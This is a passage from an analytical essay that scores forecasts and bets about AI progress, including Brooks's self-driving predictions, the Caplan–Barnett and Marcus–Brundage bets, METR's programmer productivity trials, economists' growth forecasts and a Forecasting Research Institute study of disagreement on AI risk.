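A prediction of "no earlier than 2032" is correct if the event happens in 2032, in 2080 or never, so a list of such predictions rewards general pessimism. Brooks took more risk with his "by" dates. Several of those have passed or look likely to pass without the predicted event happening, so he concludes that he was slightly too optimistic overall.

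Brooks's forecasts were much better than the car industry's. He keeps a chart of 20 forecasts about self-driving cars that leading executives made, mostly in 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by his count none has come true.

But Brooks's own largest error was being too pessimistic about driverless taxis. In January 2025 he acknowledged that Waymo's San Francisco service "looks and feels like" the one he had expected eight years later. He doesn't count this as a miss, because people still help the cars. Remote staff can tell a car to ignore a dead traffic light, and gig workers earn about $20 to close a door that a passenger left open. During a power cut in December 2025, so many cars requested confirmation at dead traffic lights that staff fell behind on replies, and stationary Waymos blocked intersections.

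Brooks puts such cases in a category called "hemming and hawing", which he added in 2025, after the service had appeared. The dependence on people is real and raises the cost of each ride. But his 2018 prediction concerned a driverless taxi service, and a remote adviser who picks a direction is not driving the car. The prediction as originally worded therefore appears to have been wrong, though it would still hold if he had written "without remote help". He accepts Waymo's kind of service for his 50-city prediction, which will almost certainly be right anyway, since Waymo would have to grow from ten cities to fifty in 2027 to prove him wrong.

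His claim to have foreseen large language models is weaker. He predicted that something "beyond deep learning" would emerge from work already published by 2018. He got the timing right, and the key paper had come out in 2017. But language models are deep learning, and he describes them in the same scorecard as built from neural networks with many more layers.

His record on robots is strong, partly because of experience, since one of his companies has put 55 million cleaning robots in homes. He also names the abilities robots lack, such as dealing with a single step in a cluttered house. His new predictions for the decade to 2036 are less precise. For example, he predicts that robots' deployable dexterity will "remain pathetic compared to human hands", which no one can grade without a measure of dexterity.

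Brooks's view of language models in 2026 is close to Marcus's: "More training doesn't make things better necessarily. Boxing things in does." He praises coding assistants as an example of real progress made by constraining models in this way.

### LeCun and Chollet on the limits of language models

In a January 2022 interview, Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then chief AI scientist at Meta, gave an unusually concrete example of something language models could not learn from text. If you push a table, an object standing on it moves too. LeCun believed that no text explains this, and that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it. By 2023, chatbots were answering such questions correctly. He could reply that a correct answer isn't the same as understanding the physical world, but his example still failed to show a limit on what the models could learn.

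In 2023 he also predicted that within five years nobody in their right mind would use autoregressive models, which generate text one piece at a time. The five years end in 2028, but these models still dominate in late 2026.

In January 2026 LeCun joined a company working on reasoning and on world models, systems that learn to predict how their surroundings will change. In *Yann LeCun, longtime critic of neurosymbolic approaches, changes teams*, Marcus, an old rival, called this a complete reversal and a vindication of his own ideas, but LeCun had been promoting world models for years. The move shows that LeCun still wants an alternative to language models, but it doesn't show that language models have reached a limit.

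François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, introduced the ARC benchmark in 2019 to test his doubts. It consists of small visual puzzles, each with a new rule that the solver has to work out from a few examples, so memorised knowledge helps little. Language models did badly on it for five years. When Chollet co-founded a prize for solving it in June 2024, the organisers announced that progress toward AGI had stalled. Six months later, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with much more computing power.

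Chollet called the result a breakthrough but denied that o3 was AGI. In 2025 he shortened how long he expected AGI to take from about ten years to about five. He had argued that larger language models alone would not solve the puzzles, and the result was consistent with this because o3 also used long chains of reasoning. But it contradicted the claim that progress had stalled. He has since released harder tests, and says he will stop and accept that AGI has arrived when people can no longer devise tasks that are easy for ordinary humans and hard for AI.

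### The claim that AI will spread slowly

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known case for slow adoption in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society greatly but over a long time. They argue that inventing a method, building useful products and getting organisations to change how they work are separate steps that move at different speeds, and they expect the full economic effects to take decades. A benchmark record therefore doesn't refute their view. In late 2025 they agreed with the leaders of the AI Futures Project that AI would probably soon beat most existing benchmarks.

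Their central prediction is still too vague and distant to score. "Decades" could mean 20 years or 60. Nothing that happened by 2026 could confirm the prediction, but rapid, widespread automation before 2030 would refute it.

Brooks's scorecard gives some support to the general idea, since he set out to predict research, hype, deployment and economic change separately. The failure of one prominent promise also gives it some support. Early in 2025 Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, claimed that AI agents would soon bring a "digital labor revolution" worth trillions of dollars. Newport, in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?*, reports that nothing comparable to Claude Code appeared outside programming. In one case ChatGPT Agent spent 14 minutes failing to choose a value from a drop-down menu. People who expected slow adoption were right about 2025, but that is only one year, and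 better agents could remove that obstacle.

The writer Freddie deBoer has turned a version of this view into a proposed bet that AI will not cause drastic economic changes by 14 February 2029. He wins only if every condition on a list holds, including that no occupational category in the official American statistics loses half its jobs. The economist Arnold Kling, in *AI and the Economy*, gives him about a 60% chance of winning and warns that some tiny category might shrink that much for reasons unrelated to AI. A long list of conditions is risky even when each one is likely to hold. For example, if ten independent conditions each have a 95% chance of holding, the chance that all ten hold is only about 60%.

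### Reading a probability off the odds

A bet forces both sides to agree on terms, and its odds reveal something about their beliefs. Someone who stakes a to win b breaks even, on average, if the chance of winning is

a / (a + b)

A person who stakes 10 to win 1 needs at least a 10/11 chance of winning, or about 91%, to break even on average. The person on the other side, who stakes 1 to win 10, needs about 9%.

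In *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), a group including the philosopher William MacAskill staked $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and one other person. MacAskill's side wins if inflation-adjusted US output per person grows by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033. The bet breaks even if the chance of such growth is 20% (60/300), so if both sides are betting to make money, MacAskill's side thinks the chance is higher and Moll's side thinks it is lower.

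| Question | Faster side's stake | Slower side's stake | Break-even chance of the faster outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image model follows three of five prompts by June 2025 | Alexander, $100 | Vitor, $100 | 50% |
| AI earns an A on five of six economics exams by January 2029 | Barnett, $500 | Caplan, $500 | 50% |
| AI can do eight of ten hard tasks by the end of 2027 | Brundage, $20,000 | Marcus, $2,000 | 91% |
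| US growth of 15% in a year by the end of 2033 | $60,000 | $240,000 | 20% |

A bet's odds give only a limit on each side's belief, and they can mislead when someone bets for publicity or when the money is tied up for years. Suppose a person pays $500 now and will receive $1,000 in six years if they are right. At 4% interest, the $500 would have grown to $633 by then, so the break-even chance is 63% instead of the 50% it would be without interest.

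Beliefs can also change after a bet is made. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, by Remmelt and Marcus (not Gary Marcus), Remmelt staked $5,000 to win $25,000 if the AI market crashed by the end of 2026, which implies he gave a crash at least a 17% chance. The bet counted a crash only if revenue fell sharply at two or more of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, so a large fall in share prices alone would not win it. Remmelt later cut his estimate to about one in eight, below the break-even point, because customers' spending kept growing.

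### Christiano and Yudkowsky on the Olympiad

Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, staked only credibility on their Olympiad forecasts, although Yudkowsky's successful one is often called a bet. Christiano set out both forecasts in early 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He put the chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 8%, and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. Christiano was the skeptic here only in that he expected slower progress.

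Christiano proposed that Yudkowsky should get "1 bit of epistemic credit" if an AI won gold. One bit means a factor of two, the ratio of Yudkowsky's 16% forecast to Christiano's 8%. Someone who had trusted the two men equally would then give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano. If no AI won gold, Christiano would gain much less, because his 92% for that outcome was only about 1.1 times Yudkowsky's 84%.

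A reader objected that doubling Yudkowsky's weight was far too strong, because neither Yudkowsky nor Christiano had studied the question much, and suggested a factor of about 1.05 instead. Christiano agreed that nobody should follow his factor of two as a rule and moved it to a footnote. He had raised his own forecast to 8% only after looking at past problems and medal thresholds.

They also disagreed about the terms. Yudkowsky had spoken of the technical capability existing by the end of 2025. Christiano, in a comment on the Manifold prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, asked for a stricter reading that required an AI built before the contest to be able to win gold. This would avoid arguments about whether a system had trained on the problems. The gold-medal results of July 2025 favour Yudkowsky.

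But Christiano had also given a 4% chance to an AI solving the contest's hardest problem. The 2025 systems solved five of the six problems but not the hardest, so that forecast held up. He had said in advance that a gold medal without the hardest problem would change his mind less, and that meeting the challenge might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. Because he stated these reactions beforehand, readers could see whether he was making excuses afterwards.

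### Barnett and Caplan on exams

In January 2023 the economist Bryan Caplan gave ChatGPT his labour economics midterm, and it got a D. In *AI Bet!*, Caplan argued that at least 95% of new technologies promise far too much and deliver too little. Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch AI, bet him $500 at even odds that by 30 January 2029 an AI would get an A on at least five of Caplan's six most recent midterms. Barnett paid in advance, on terms adjusted for expected inflation. He can appeal against unfair grading to another economist, who may replace an exam, and the bet is cancelled if more than four exams have to be replaced.

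Three months later, GPT-4 took the same midterm and scored 73 out of 100, where 60 was enough for an A. Caplan had expected a C that year and a B in three years, and he wrote that "Base rates have clearly failed me" (*GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*). He didn't concede the bet, because he still saw a 10% to 15% chance of winning by luck. To rule out luck or leaked answers, he then gave GPT-4 a newer exam, and it scored 74 out of 90 (*GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*, 2023). Barnett doubted that GPT-4 was yet good enough to win the bet (*GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*).

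Caplan mistakenly treated a figure for all new technologies as strong evidence about one exam, when models were already improving quickly. But he responded well by saying what he had expected, admitting that the result was far outside it, and giving a new probability. Testing his wider doubt, that AI would disappoint as a technology, requires other evidence, because students' exams overlap only partly with paid work.

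Barnett had himself bet on slower progress a year earlier. In 2022 he and Tamay Besiroglu offered even odds that AI would reach no more than one of seven milestones by the start of 2026. Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* lists the milestones, which included 90% on the MATH benchmark, a mathematical Olympiad gold medal and a robot that could reliably wash and put away dishes. Barnett and Besiroglu lost because AI reached the two mathematical milestones, though no robot met the dishwashing one. A varied set of milestones is a fairer test than a single one, but when two of seven are enough, progress in mathematics alone can decide the bet.

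### Scott Alexander's pictures

In June 2022 the image generator DALL-E 2 could not reliably combine the parts of a scene. It might put the lipstick on the astronaut when asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, expected such problems to disappear within months. A commenter called Vitor thought a real solution would need AI close to human intelligence. They bet $100 on five prompts, with ten images for each. Alexander would win if the best model of June 2025 got every detail right in at least one image for three of the five prompts.

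*Now I Really Won That AI Bet* describes how Alexander declared victory after three months, using pictures from Google's Imagen. Readers protested, and graders at the data-labelling company Surge AI credited him with only one of the five prompts. In January 2024 the graders tried DALL-E 3 and credited him with two. Many forecasters had expected him to win by then. On Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022), 85 people had put the chance at 90%, but the question resolved as no. On 1 June 2025 ChatGPT 4o got all five prompts right on the first try, and the agreed judge, the writer Gwern, ruled for Alexander.

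Alexander won the $100 bet, but his original forecast of a few months was wrong. It took more than two years, and possibly three, before a model could pass.

In *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepted the result but rejected the conclusion that AI had mastered compositionality, the ability to build a whole correctly from its parts. The five prompts had been public for three years, so companies could have trained models on them. Within minutes, Marcus found new prompts that failed. When asked for a bear with three heads and a bicycle without wheels, ChatGPT 4o drew two heads and one wheel. Alexander also reported that it failed a more complicated prompt. In early 2024, the Surge AI graders had already questioned how well the bet measured image understanding.

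Marcus predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027. "Easy" is vague, but his own search could serve as a test. He found half a dozen failures in less than an hour, each obvious to a teenager. If he or someone similar can't do the same with the best image model in December 2027, his prediction will have failed.

### Brundage against Marcus

Marcus has been offering bets for years. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*, challenged Musk over his forecasts for AI. Musk did not accept, so the offer shows only what Wadhwa and Marcus were willing to risk. At the end of 2024, Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, who had recently left a policy job at OpenAI. Under the terms in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* (Marcus and Brundage), Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027,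 without a separate system for each.

An ordinary adult can do four of the tasks, such as following a new film or learning a new video game. Two need expert ability: writing sound legal briefs and producing 10,000 lines of bug-free code. The other four are writing Pulitzer-worthy books, writing Oscar-worthy screenplays, making Nobel-worthy discoveries, and turning mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. Even if AI masters the six easier tasks, Brundage needs two of these four to win. The mathematical results of 2026 make the proof task look much more achievable, and the judges might count some of those results as Nobel-level discoveries.

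Brundage staked $20,000 against $2,000, so the odds imply that he gave himself at least a 91% chance of winning. Both men have promised their stakes to charity whatever happens, and the winner chooses where the money goes. If each would have donated that much anyway, Brundage risks losing control of $20,000 to gain control of $2,000, and the break-even chance is still 91%. But losing would then hurt him less than losing money he had planned to keep, so the bet is weaker evidence of his confidence.

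Marcus rightly asks readers not to infer his beliefs from the odds of his bet with Miles Brundage, because anyone who gave Brundage less than a 91% chance of winning would expect to gain by taking Marcus's side. In early 2025, 54 forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance.

The terms leave room for dispute because the judges have broad discretion. They may decide that a task is feasible even if nobody has built a system for it, as long as building one would take no more than about $1 million in computing and ten weeks of a person's work. After complaints that the proof task was too hard, the two men limited it to proofs that build on existing libraries of formal mathematics.

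### Lost bets and moving goalposts

A skeptic can lose a bet and still be right, because every test is narrower than the claim behind it. A company may train for the test, or the test may turn out not to require the ability in question. Getting five image prompts right did not prove that AI had mastered composition in general, nor did an Olympiad gold prove that it could do research.

The second objection was made publicly before the result. *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* describes a LessWrong user's bet with Michael Vassar on the Olympiad. A commenter replied that proving a major theorem takes quite different abilities from winning a contest, and gave AI a 30% to 35% chance of gold without training on past problems. In 2026 AI passed the harder test of proving a major theorem too, so skeptics can no longer use the gap between contests and research to dismiss the Olympiad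 result.

A skeptic who uses this defence is moving the goalposts if they call a test decisive and then dismiss it as irrelevant once AI passes it, or if they propose each new test only after AI has passed the last one. Even a skeptic with a fair defence should lose some confidence when AI passes a test. Suppose a skeptic is 90% sure that present methods can't produce general understanding, and that AI has a 20% chance of passing a certain test if the skeptic is right and an 80% chance if the skeptic is wrong. After a pass, the skeptic's confidence should fall from 90% to 69%. Passing a second independent test of the same kind would lower it to 36%, and a third to 12%. If all three passes depend on one advance in AI, the skeptic's confidence should fall by less, but it should still end up below 90%.

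People who expect fast progress can also move goalposts. Brooks points out that in 2017 "self-driving" meant a car that needed no human help, and that companies now use the term for taxis with remote staff. An executive who promised a car that needed no human help can't claim success with these taxis, and Brooks likewise can't add a requirement to his own prediction after the taxis arrive.

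## Forecasts of AI's effects on work and the economy

Most of the forecasts scored so far concern what AI can do, and forecasters have usually underestimated its progress on benchmarks and in mathematics. That doesn't show that they also underestimate how much AI helps its users. Respondents to AI Digest and LEAP underestimated AI companies' revenue, but revenue measures what customers pay, not how much more they produce. The best-known attempt to measure AI's effect on productivity found that forecasters had greatly overestimated it.

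### METR's trial of programmers

In the first half of 2025, METR paid 16 experienced programmers $150 an hour to do their usual work on large open-source projects, sometimes with AI and sometimes without it. They were all regular contributors and had worked on their project for an average of five years. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), each programmer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix or features to add, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. In total, the programmers worked on 246 tasks, which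 averaged two hours each, and reported their own times.

If researchers measure productivity by lines of code or finished tasks, AI can seem to raise it just by writing longer code or leading people to split one job into several. Defining the tasks before randomly assigning them avoids this common problem.

METR also described the trial to 34 experts in economics and 54 in machine learning, and offered most of them up to $50 for an accurate forecast. The table converts everyone's average percentage into minutes for a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

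| Source | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Economics experts' forecast | 61 |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 62 |
| Programmers' forecast | 76 |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | 80 |
| Measured result | 119 |

The tasks took 19% longer with AI. The confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% longer, so the slowdown may have been small, but even a 2% slowdown is far from what anyone predicted. The result is therefore stronger evidence that forecasters were wrong than that AI slowed people down.

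After months of using the tools, the programmers still believed that AI had saved them time. They could tell long tasks from short ones reasonably well (their predicted and actual times had a correlation of about 0.6), but they misjudged how much AI contributed. A programmer's impression that AI has doubled their speed is therefore weak evidence that it has.

Becker and colleagues looked at 21 possible explanations and found some support for five: the programmers were too optimistic about AI, they already knew their projects very well, the projects were large and complex, the AI was unreliable, and it lacked unwritten knowledge about the code. The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its work.

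The main objection is that these programmers were unusual. A newcomer to a small project has more to gain from AI than someone with five years' experience of a large one. Only 44% had used Cursor before, although those who had were slowed by a similar amount. People who relied heavily on AI may also have declined to take part. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) found that programmers with access to a code-completion tool finished 26% more tasks, based on earlier experiments with 4,867 programmers at three companies. However, those experiments counted finished tasks, which METR's design avoids.

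The trial also provides only one outcome for judging all 88 experts, and the same benchmark results could have misled them all.

### What METR found with newer tools

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. In February, METR (2026) reported that AI had cut the returning programmers' time by 18% (with an interval from 38% less time to 9% more) and the newcomers' by 4% (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero.

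METR warns that the data are unreliable and probably understate the benefit, because the people and tasks that gained most from AI were missing. Some programmers refused to join because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI. Among those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, and people who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long each task took.

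*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, by the blogger TFD (2026), reanalysed the data and estimated a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The reanalysis couldn't include tasks that nobody submitted. Such trials will become harder to run as AI becomes more useful, because fewer people will agree to work without it.

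Surveys avoid that problem but depend on people's impressions. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers about their gains from AI in early 2026. The median answers were that AI made them three times as fast but their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question's wording. Speed and value differ because people use AI for things they would otherwise have skipped. A researcher might build an interactive chart in an hour instead of two days, but the chart may not matter much to the project.

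The same people estimated that AI was already making their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, during the months when METR's first trial measured a slowdown. The trial's participants were different people doing different work, so both findings could be true. But METR's own staff, who knew about the trial, gave lower estimates than any other group. In a separate analysis of seven staff members' sessions with a coding agent, METR (2026) estimated time savings of 1.5 to 13 times on the tasks where they used it, and treated this as a rough upper limit on their real gain.

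This evidence suggests that AI was speeding up many programmers by early 2026, though by less than they thought. The experts' 2025 forecasts may therefore have been right about the direction but too early. Anyone who cites the 19% slowdown as a fact about current AI is relying on results from tools more than a year out of date.

### More code, but few more releases

Faster coding should eventually produce more finished software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tested this with data on more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a site where people store and share code. It compared programmers who adopted AI tools with similarly active ones from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of code completion, agents that work alongside a programmer and agents that work alone.

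| Measure | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

A forecast that AI would multiply programmers' output could look far too low or far too high, depending on which row the forecaster meant. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces. The number of new apps had risen in most of them since mid-2025, but total use of newly launched apps had not risen in any.

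Their explanation is that people still have to review, combine and release the code. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort at each stage, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. If the two have equal weight, and both start at 1, the standard formula is

output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

With equal weights on code and human effort, doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises output by 21%. Ten times as much code raises it by 26%, and so does an unlimited amount. The equal weights are only an illustration, but with any weights, adding code alone raises output only up to a limit.

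He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, saw the same pressure inside one company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests per engineer within a year. The monthly average per active programmer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The paper's cautious estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46, and other changes across the company may account for the rest of the increase.

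The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. The company didn't have to undo changes more often, which is some evidence against a sudden fall in quality, but that measure can miss faults that take longer to appear. The gain was 44% in projects started since 2022 and 12% in older ones, though the 12% could have been chance. The difference fits METR's finding that AI helped least in large, mature projects.

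By April 2026, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-written. Amodei had predicted that figure for September 2025, so his forecast came true there within about 13 months of when he made it. But programmers were submitting only about twice as many changes as before, so AI's share of the code is a poor guide to its effect on output.

METR (2026) cautioned, in discussing coding gains at Anthropic, that twice as much code may not be worth twice as much. AI may use more than twice as many lines for the same function, and some of its code may be worth only 5% to 20% as much as normal code because nobody would have thought it worth writing before.

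### Why a score can rise long before an effect

Suppose a software project takes 100 hours, and writing code takes 30 of them. A new model then writes code ten times as fast.

| Change | Average hours per project |
|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 |
| AI cuts coding from 30 hours to 3 | 73 |
| People spend 10 more hours checking the code | 83 |
| Only half of all teams use the model | 91.5 |

A benchmark measures only the coding and leaves out most of the other 70 hours, in which people decide what to build, talk to customers and test the product. Its standard may also be lower than the job's. METR (2026) asked four people who maintain software projects to review 296 AI-written changes to code from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that they would have rejected about half of the changes that had passed the benchmark's automatic tests. The reviewers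 also accepted only 68% of human-written changes that the projects had adopted. But OpenAI has found that some tests are too strict, because they check for one particular solution.

Checking and revising AI output uses up some of the time that AI saves. Workers surveyed by Epoch AI said they revised 27% of AI outputs fairly extensively and largely redid another 5%.

Adoption delays the effect further, and companies need time after buying a tool to get its full benefit. At the company He and colleagues studied, the estimated gain rose from 1.51 times after three months of use to 1.99 times after nine.

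Finally, the hours saved may not produce more finished projects if every project has to pass through the same bottleneck. If the company's reviewers can handle only 5% more projects than before, output will rise by 5% at most, however fast the programmers become.

A better model may then improve the score without changing much else. If it writes the code in one hour instead of three, the project still takes 81 hours. But if AI also takes over the extra checking and half of the other 70 hours of work, the total falls to 36. Effects can therefore stay small for years and then grow quickly, so it is risky to forecast by extending a slow trend. Companies are already trying to remove the review bottleneck. According to *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), the software company StrongDM tells its AI agents that people must not review code.

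Hinton skipped these steps in 2016 when he advised people to stop training radiologists. His advice would not have followed even if AI had soon read scans better than radiologists, because forecasting employment requires estimating demand as well as ability. Suppose reading scans takes half of a radiologist's time and AI halves it. Each patient then needs 25% less of a radiologist's time, but if cheaper scans lead doctors to order a third more of them, hospitals need as many radiologists as before.

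### What economists expect

Economists tend to expect these delays to last. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists from companies and policy organisations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Respondents gave overall forecasts for the American economy, and separate forecasts assuming slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks.

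On average, economists gave a 39% chance to slow AI progress, 47% to moderate and 14% to rapid. These are their median economic forecasts, with the official figures from the time of the survey.

| Measure | Official figure | 2030, overall forecast | 2030, slow AI progress | 2030, rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly GDP growth, five-year average | 2.4% | 2.5% | 2.0% | 3.3% |
| Yearly growth in labour productivity | 1.9% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 3.2% |
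| Share of adults working or seeking work | 62.6% | 61.0% | 61.5% | about 59% |

These economists are slightly more optimistic than most government and private forecasters, who expect GDP growth of about 2%. If AI progresses rapidly, the economists expect growth of 3.5% a year in the late 2040s, compared with 4.0% for superforecasters, 4.5% for the public and 5.3% for AI specialists. In 2025 Amodei suggested that unemployment could reach 10% to 20% within five years, but the economists' median forecast for 2030 is 6% even with rapid AI progress.

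*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, reports that the economists' reasons include the decades that electricity and personal computers took to raise productivity, an ageing population, and shortages of energy and chips. Karger and colleagues add that respondents may have stayed too close to past growth rates because the survey displayed those rates prominently.

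It is too early to score these forecasts. The share of adults working or seeking work had fallen to 62% by February 2026. That is more than a third of the fall the economists forecast by 2030, in about a fifth of the time, but an ageing population also lowers the share. The evidence on young workers is mixed. Karger and colleagues cite an American study that found a 13% relative fall in employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. A Danish study found a similar fall, but no strong link between the fall and employers' adoption of AI. A single quarter of GDP growth can't show whether the growth forecasts are right, because they are for five-year averages.

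### Whether the disagreement is about AI or economics

The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how capable it will become. Karger and colleagues tested this by splitting the variance in economists' forecasts by source, much as LEAP's organisers had done. For GDP growth in 2030, about 84% of the variance came from each economist's own uncertainty. Disagreement about growth under a given AI scenario made up 16.1%, and disagreement about which scenario would happen made up only 0.3%.

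The last figure is tiny because most economists don't expect the scenario to change growth much. A quarter of them gave rapid progress a chance of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. If rapid progress adds about one percentage point to growth, raising its probability from 6.7% to 20% raises the overall forecast by only 0.13 points. By contrast, the middle half of their growth forecasts under rapid progress ran from 2.9% to 4.5%, a range of 1.6 points.

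However, the method understates the role of capability. Karger and colleagues had to combine the slow and moderate scenarios because they had not asked for ranges in each. An economist who expects slow progress and one who expects moderate therefore appear to disagree about AI's effects rather than its capability. The middle half of economists put the probability of slow progress between 17% and 60%. Median growth forecasts were 2.0% for the slow scenario and 2.6% for the moderate one, so that difference in probability could shift a forecast by about 0.26 percentage points, twice as much as the disagreement about rapid progress.

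Karger and colleagues also acknowledge that two people may imagine different systems when they read "rapid", and that their sample may leave out the people in industry with the most extreme expectations. So Cunningham could be right about the gap between AI companies and economists, even if economists disagree with each other mostly about AI's effects.

### Skeptics who doubt only the effects

Suppose Anna gives a 60% chance that AI will greatly speed up economic growth by 2035, and Ben gives 10%. Assume this can't happen unless AI becomes able to do most office work. Each forecast is then the chance that AI gains that ability by 2035, multiplied by the chance that it greatly speeds up growth by then if it does.

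| | Chance of the ability | Chance of the effect, given the ability | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 80% | 75% | 60% |
| Ben | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Ben, if certain of the ability | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| Ben, if he shared Anna's view of effects | 50% | 75% | 37.5% |

Even if Ben accepts that forecasters have underestimated AI's progress on benchmarks, and becomes certain that AI will have the ability, his forecast can still be far below Anna's. To move him further, she needs evidence about AI's effects, such as software releases rising as fast as the amount of code written, or productivity growth near the 3.2% that economists expect if AI progresses rapidly.

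Ben needs evidence for his 20% too. If he doubts the effects because AI makes too many mistakes, his doubt is about capability, and he should give it up as models become more reliable. If he thinks reviewers, regulators or customers will hold AI back, he should say which he expects to be the bottleneck and for how long. Anna could then check his prediction well before 2035.

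## Experiments in which opposing forecasters tried to persuade each other

Anna and Ben could also try to settle their disagreement by talking. The Forecasting Research Institute has tested this with people who disagree far more than Anna and Ben do. In its 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 2.13%. Neither group persuaded the other much, even though the tournament offered prizes for persuasion.

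Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI risk before, and that a couple of months of discussion that also covered a dozen other questions was too little to absorb them. The institute responded to such criticisms with a more intensive experiment in April and May 2023, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out what evidence would change their minds.

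### Two months of argument

The institute recruited 11 skeptics from the 2022 tournament, including nine superforecasters and two domain experts. All had given less than a 1% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and their written reasoning had impressed the organisers or other participants. The institute then recruited 11 "concerned" people likely to give more than a 10% chance of existential catastrophe. It found them through staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and through a wider search for AI safety researchers and generalists who knew AI well.

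An existential catastrophe meant human extinction or a collapse that kept either the population below one million or world output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The skeptics doubted that AI would cause this by 2100, but most of them expected very capable AI by then.

Over eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The skeptics read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on why this century may be decisive, and most of them questioned specialists from DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. The two groups debated on a private forum. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they tried to summarise each other's views.

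The median skeptic moved from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the median concerned participant moved from 25% to 20%. The gap between them shrank by about a fifth in percentage points but only about 8% in log odds, a scale on which moving from 0.1% to 0.2% counts about as much as moving from 20% to 33%.

Even this small convergence owed little to the discussions. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but three of the six said they did so because governments and the public were responding to AI risk. Among the skeptics, five raised their forecasts and four lowered them. One skeptic multiplied a forecast by ten after noticing that it was inconsistent with their belief that they had a 50% chance of changing it within seven years, almost certainly upward. GPT-4 had just come out, and the project had no control group of similar people who followed the same news without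 talking to the other side, so the effect of the discussions can't be measured.

### How to score a crux

The participants and organisers collected about 250 ideas for cruxes, mostly events that might happen by 2030. The institute turned the most promising into 33 questions that took participants about ten minutes each, and four that took about an hour. Participants estimated the chance that the answer would be yes, and the chance of catastrophe if it was. The institute then calculated their forecast of catastrophe if the answer was no, since the forecasts for yes and no, weighted by the chance of each answer, must average to the current forecast.

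A good crux for one person has a real chance of going either way and would change that person's forecast. Rosenberg and colleagues combine these into the "value of information", the amount by which someone expects the answer to improve their log score on the catastrophe question. If p is the current forecast and q is the forecast after an answer, that answer is worth

D(q) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

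and the question is worth

P(yes) × D(forecast if yes) + P(no) × D(forecast if no)

They then compare this with the most any question could be worth, which is the value of knowing for certain whether AI causes a catastrophe.

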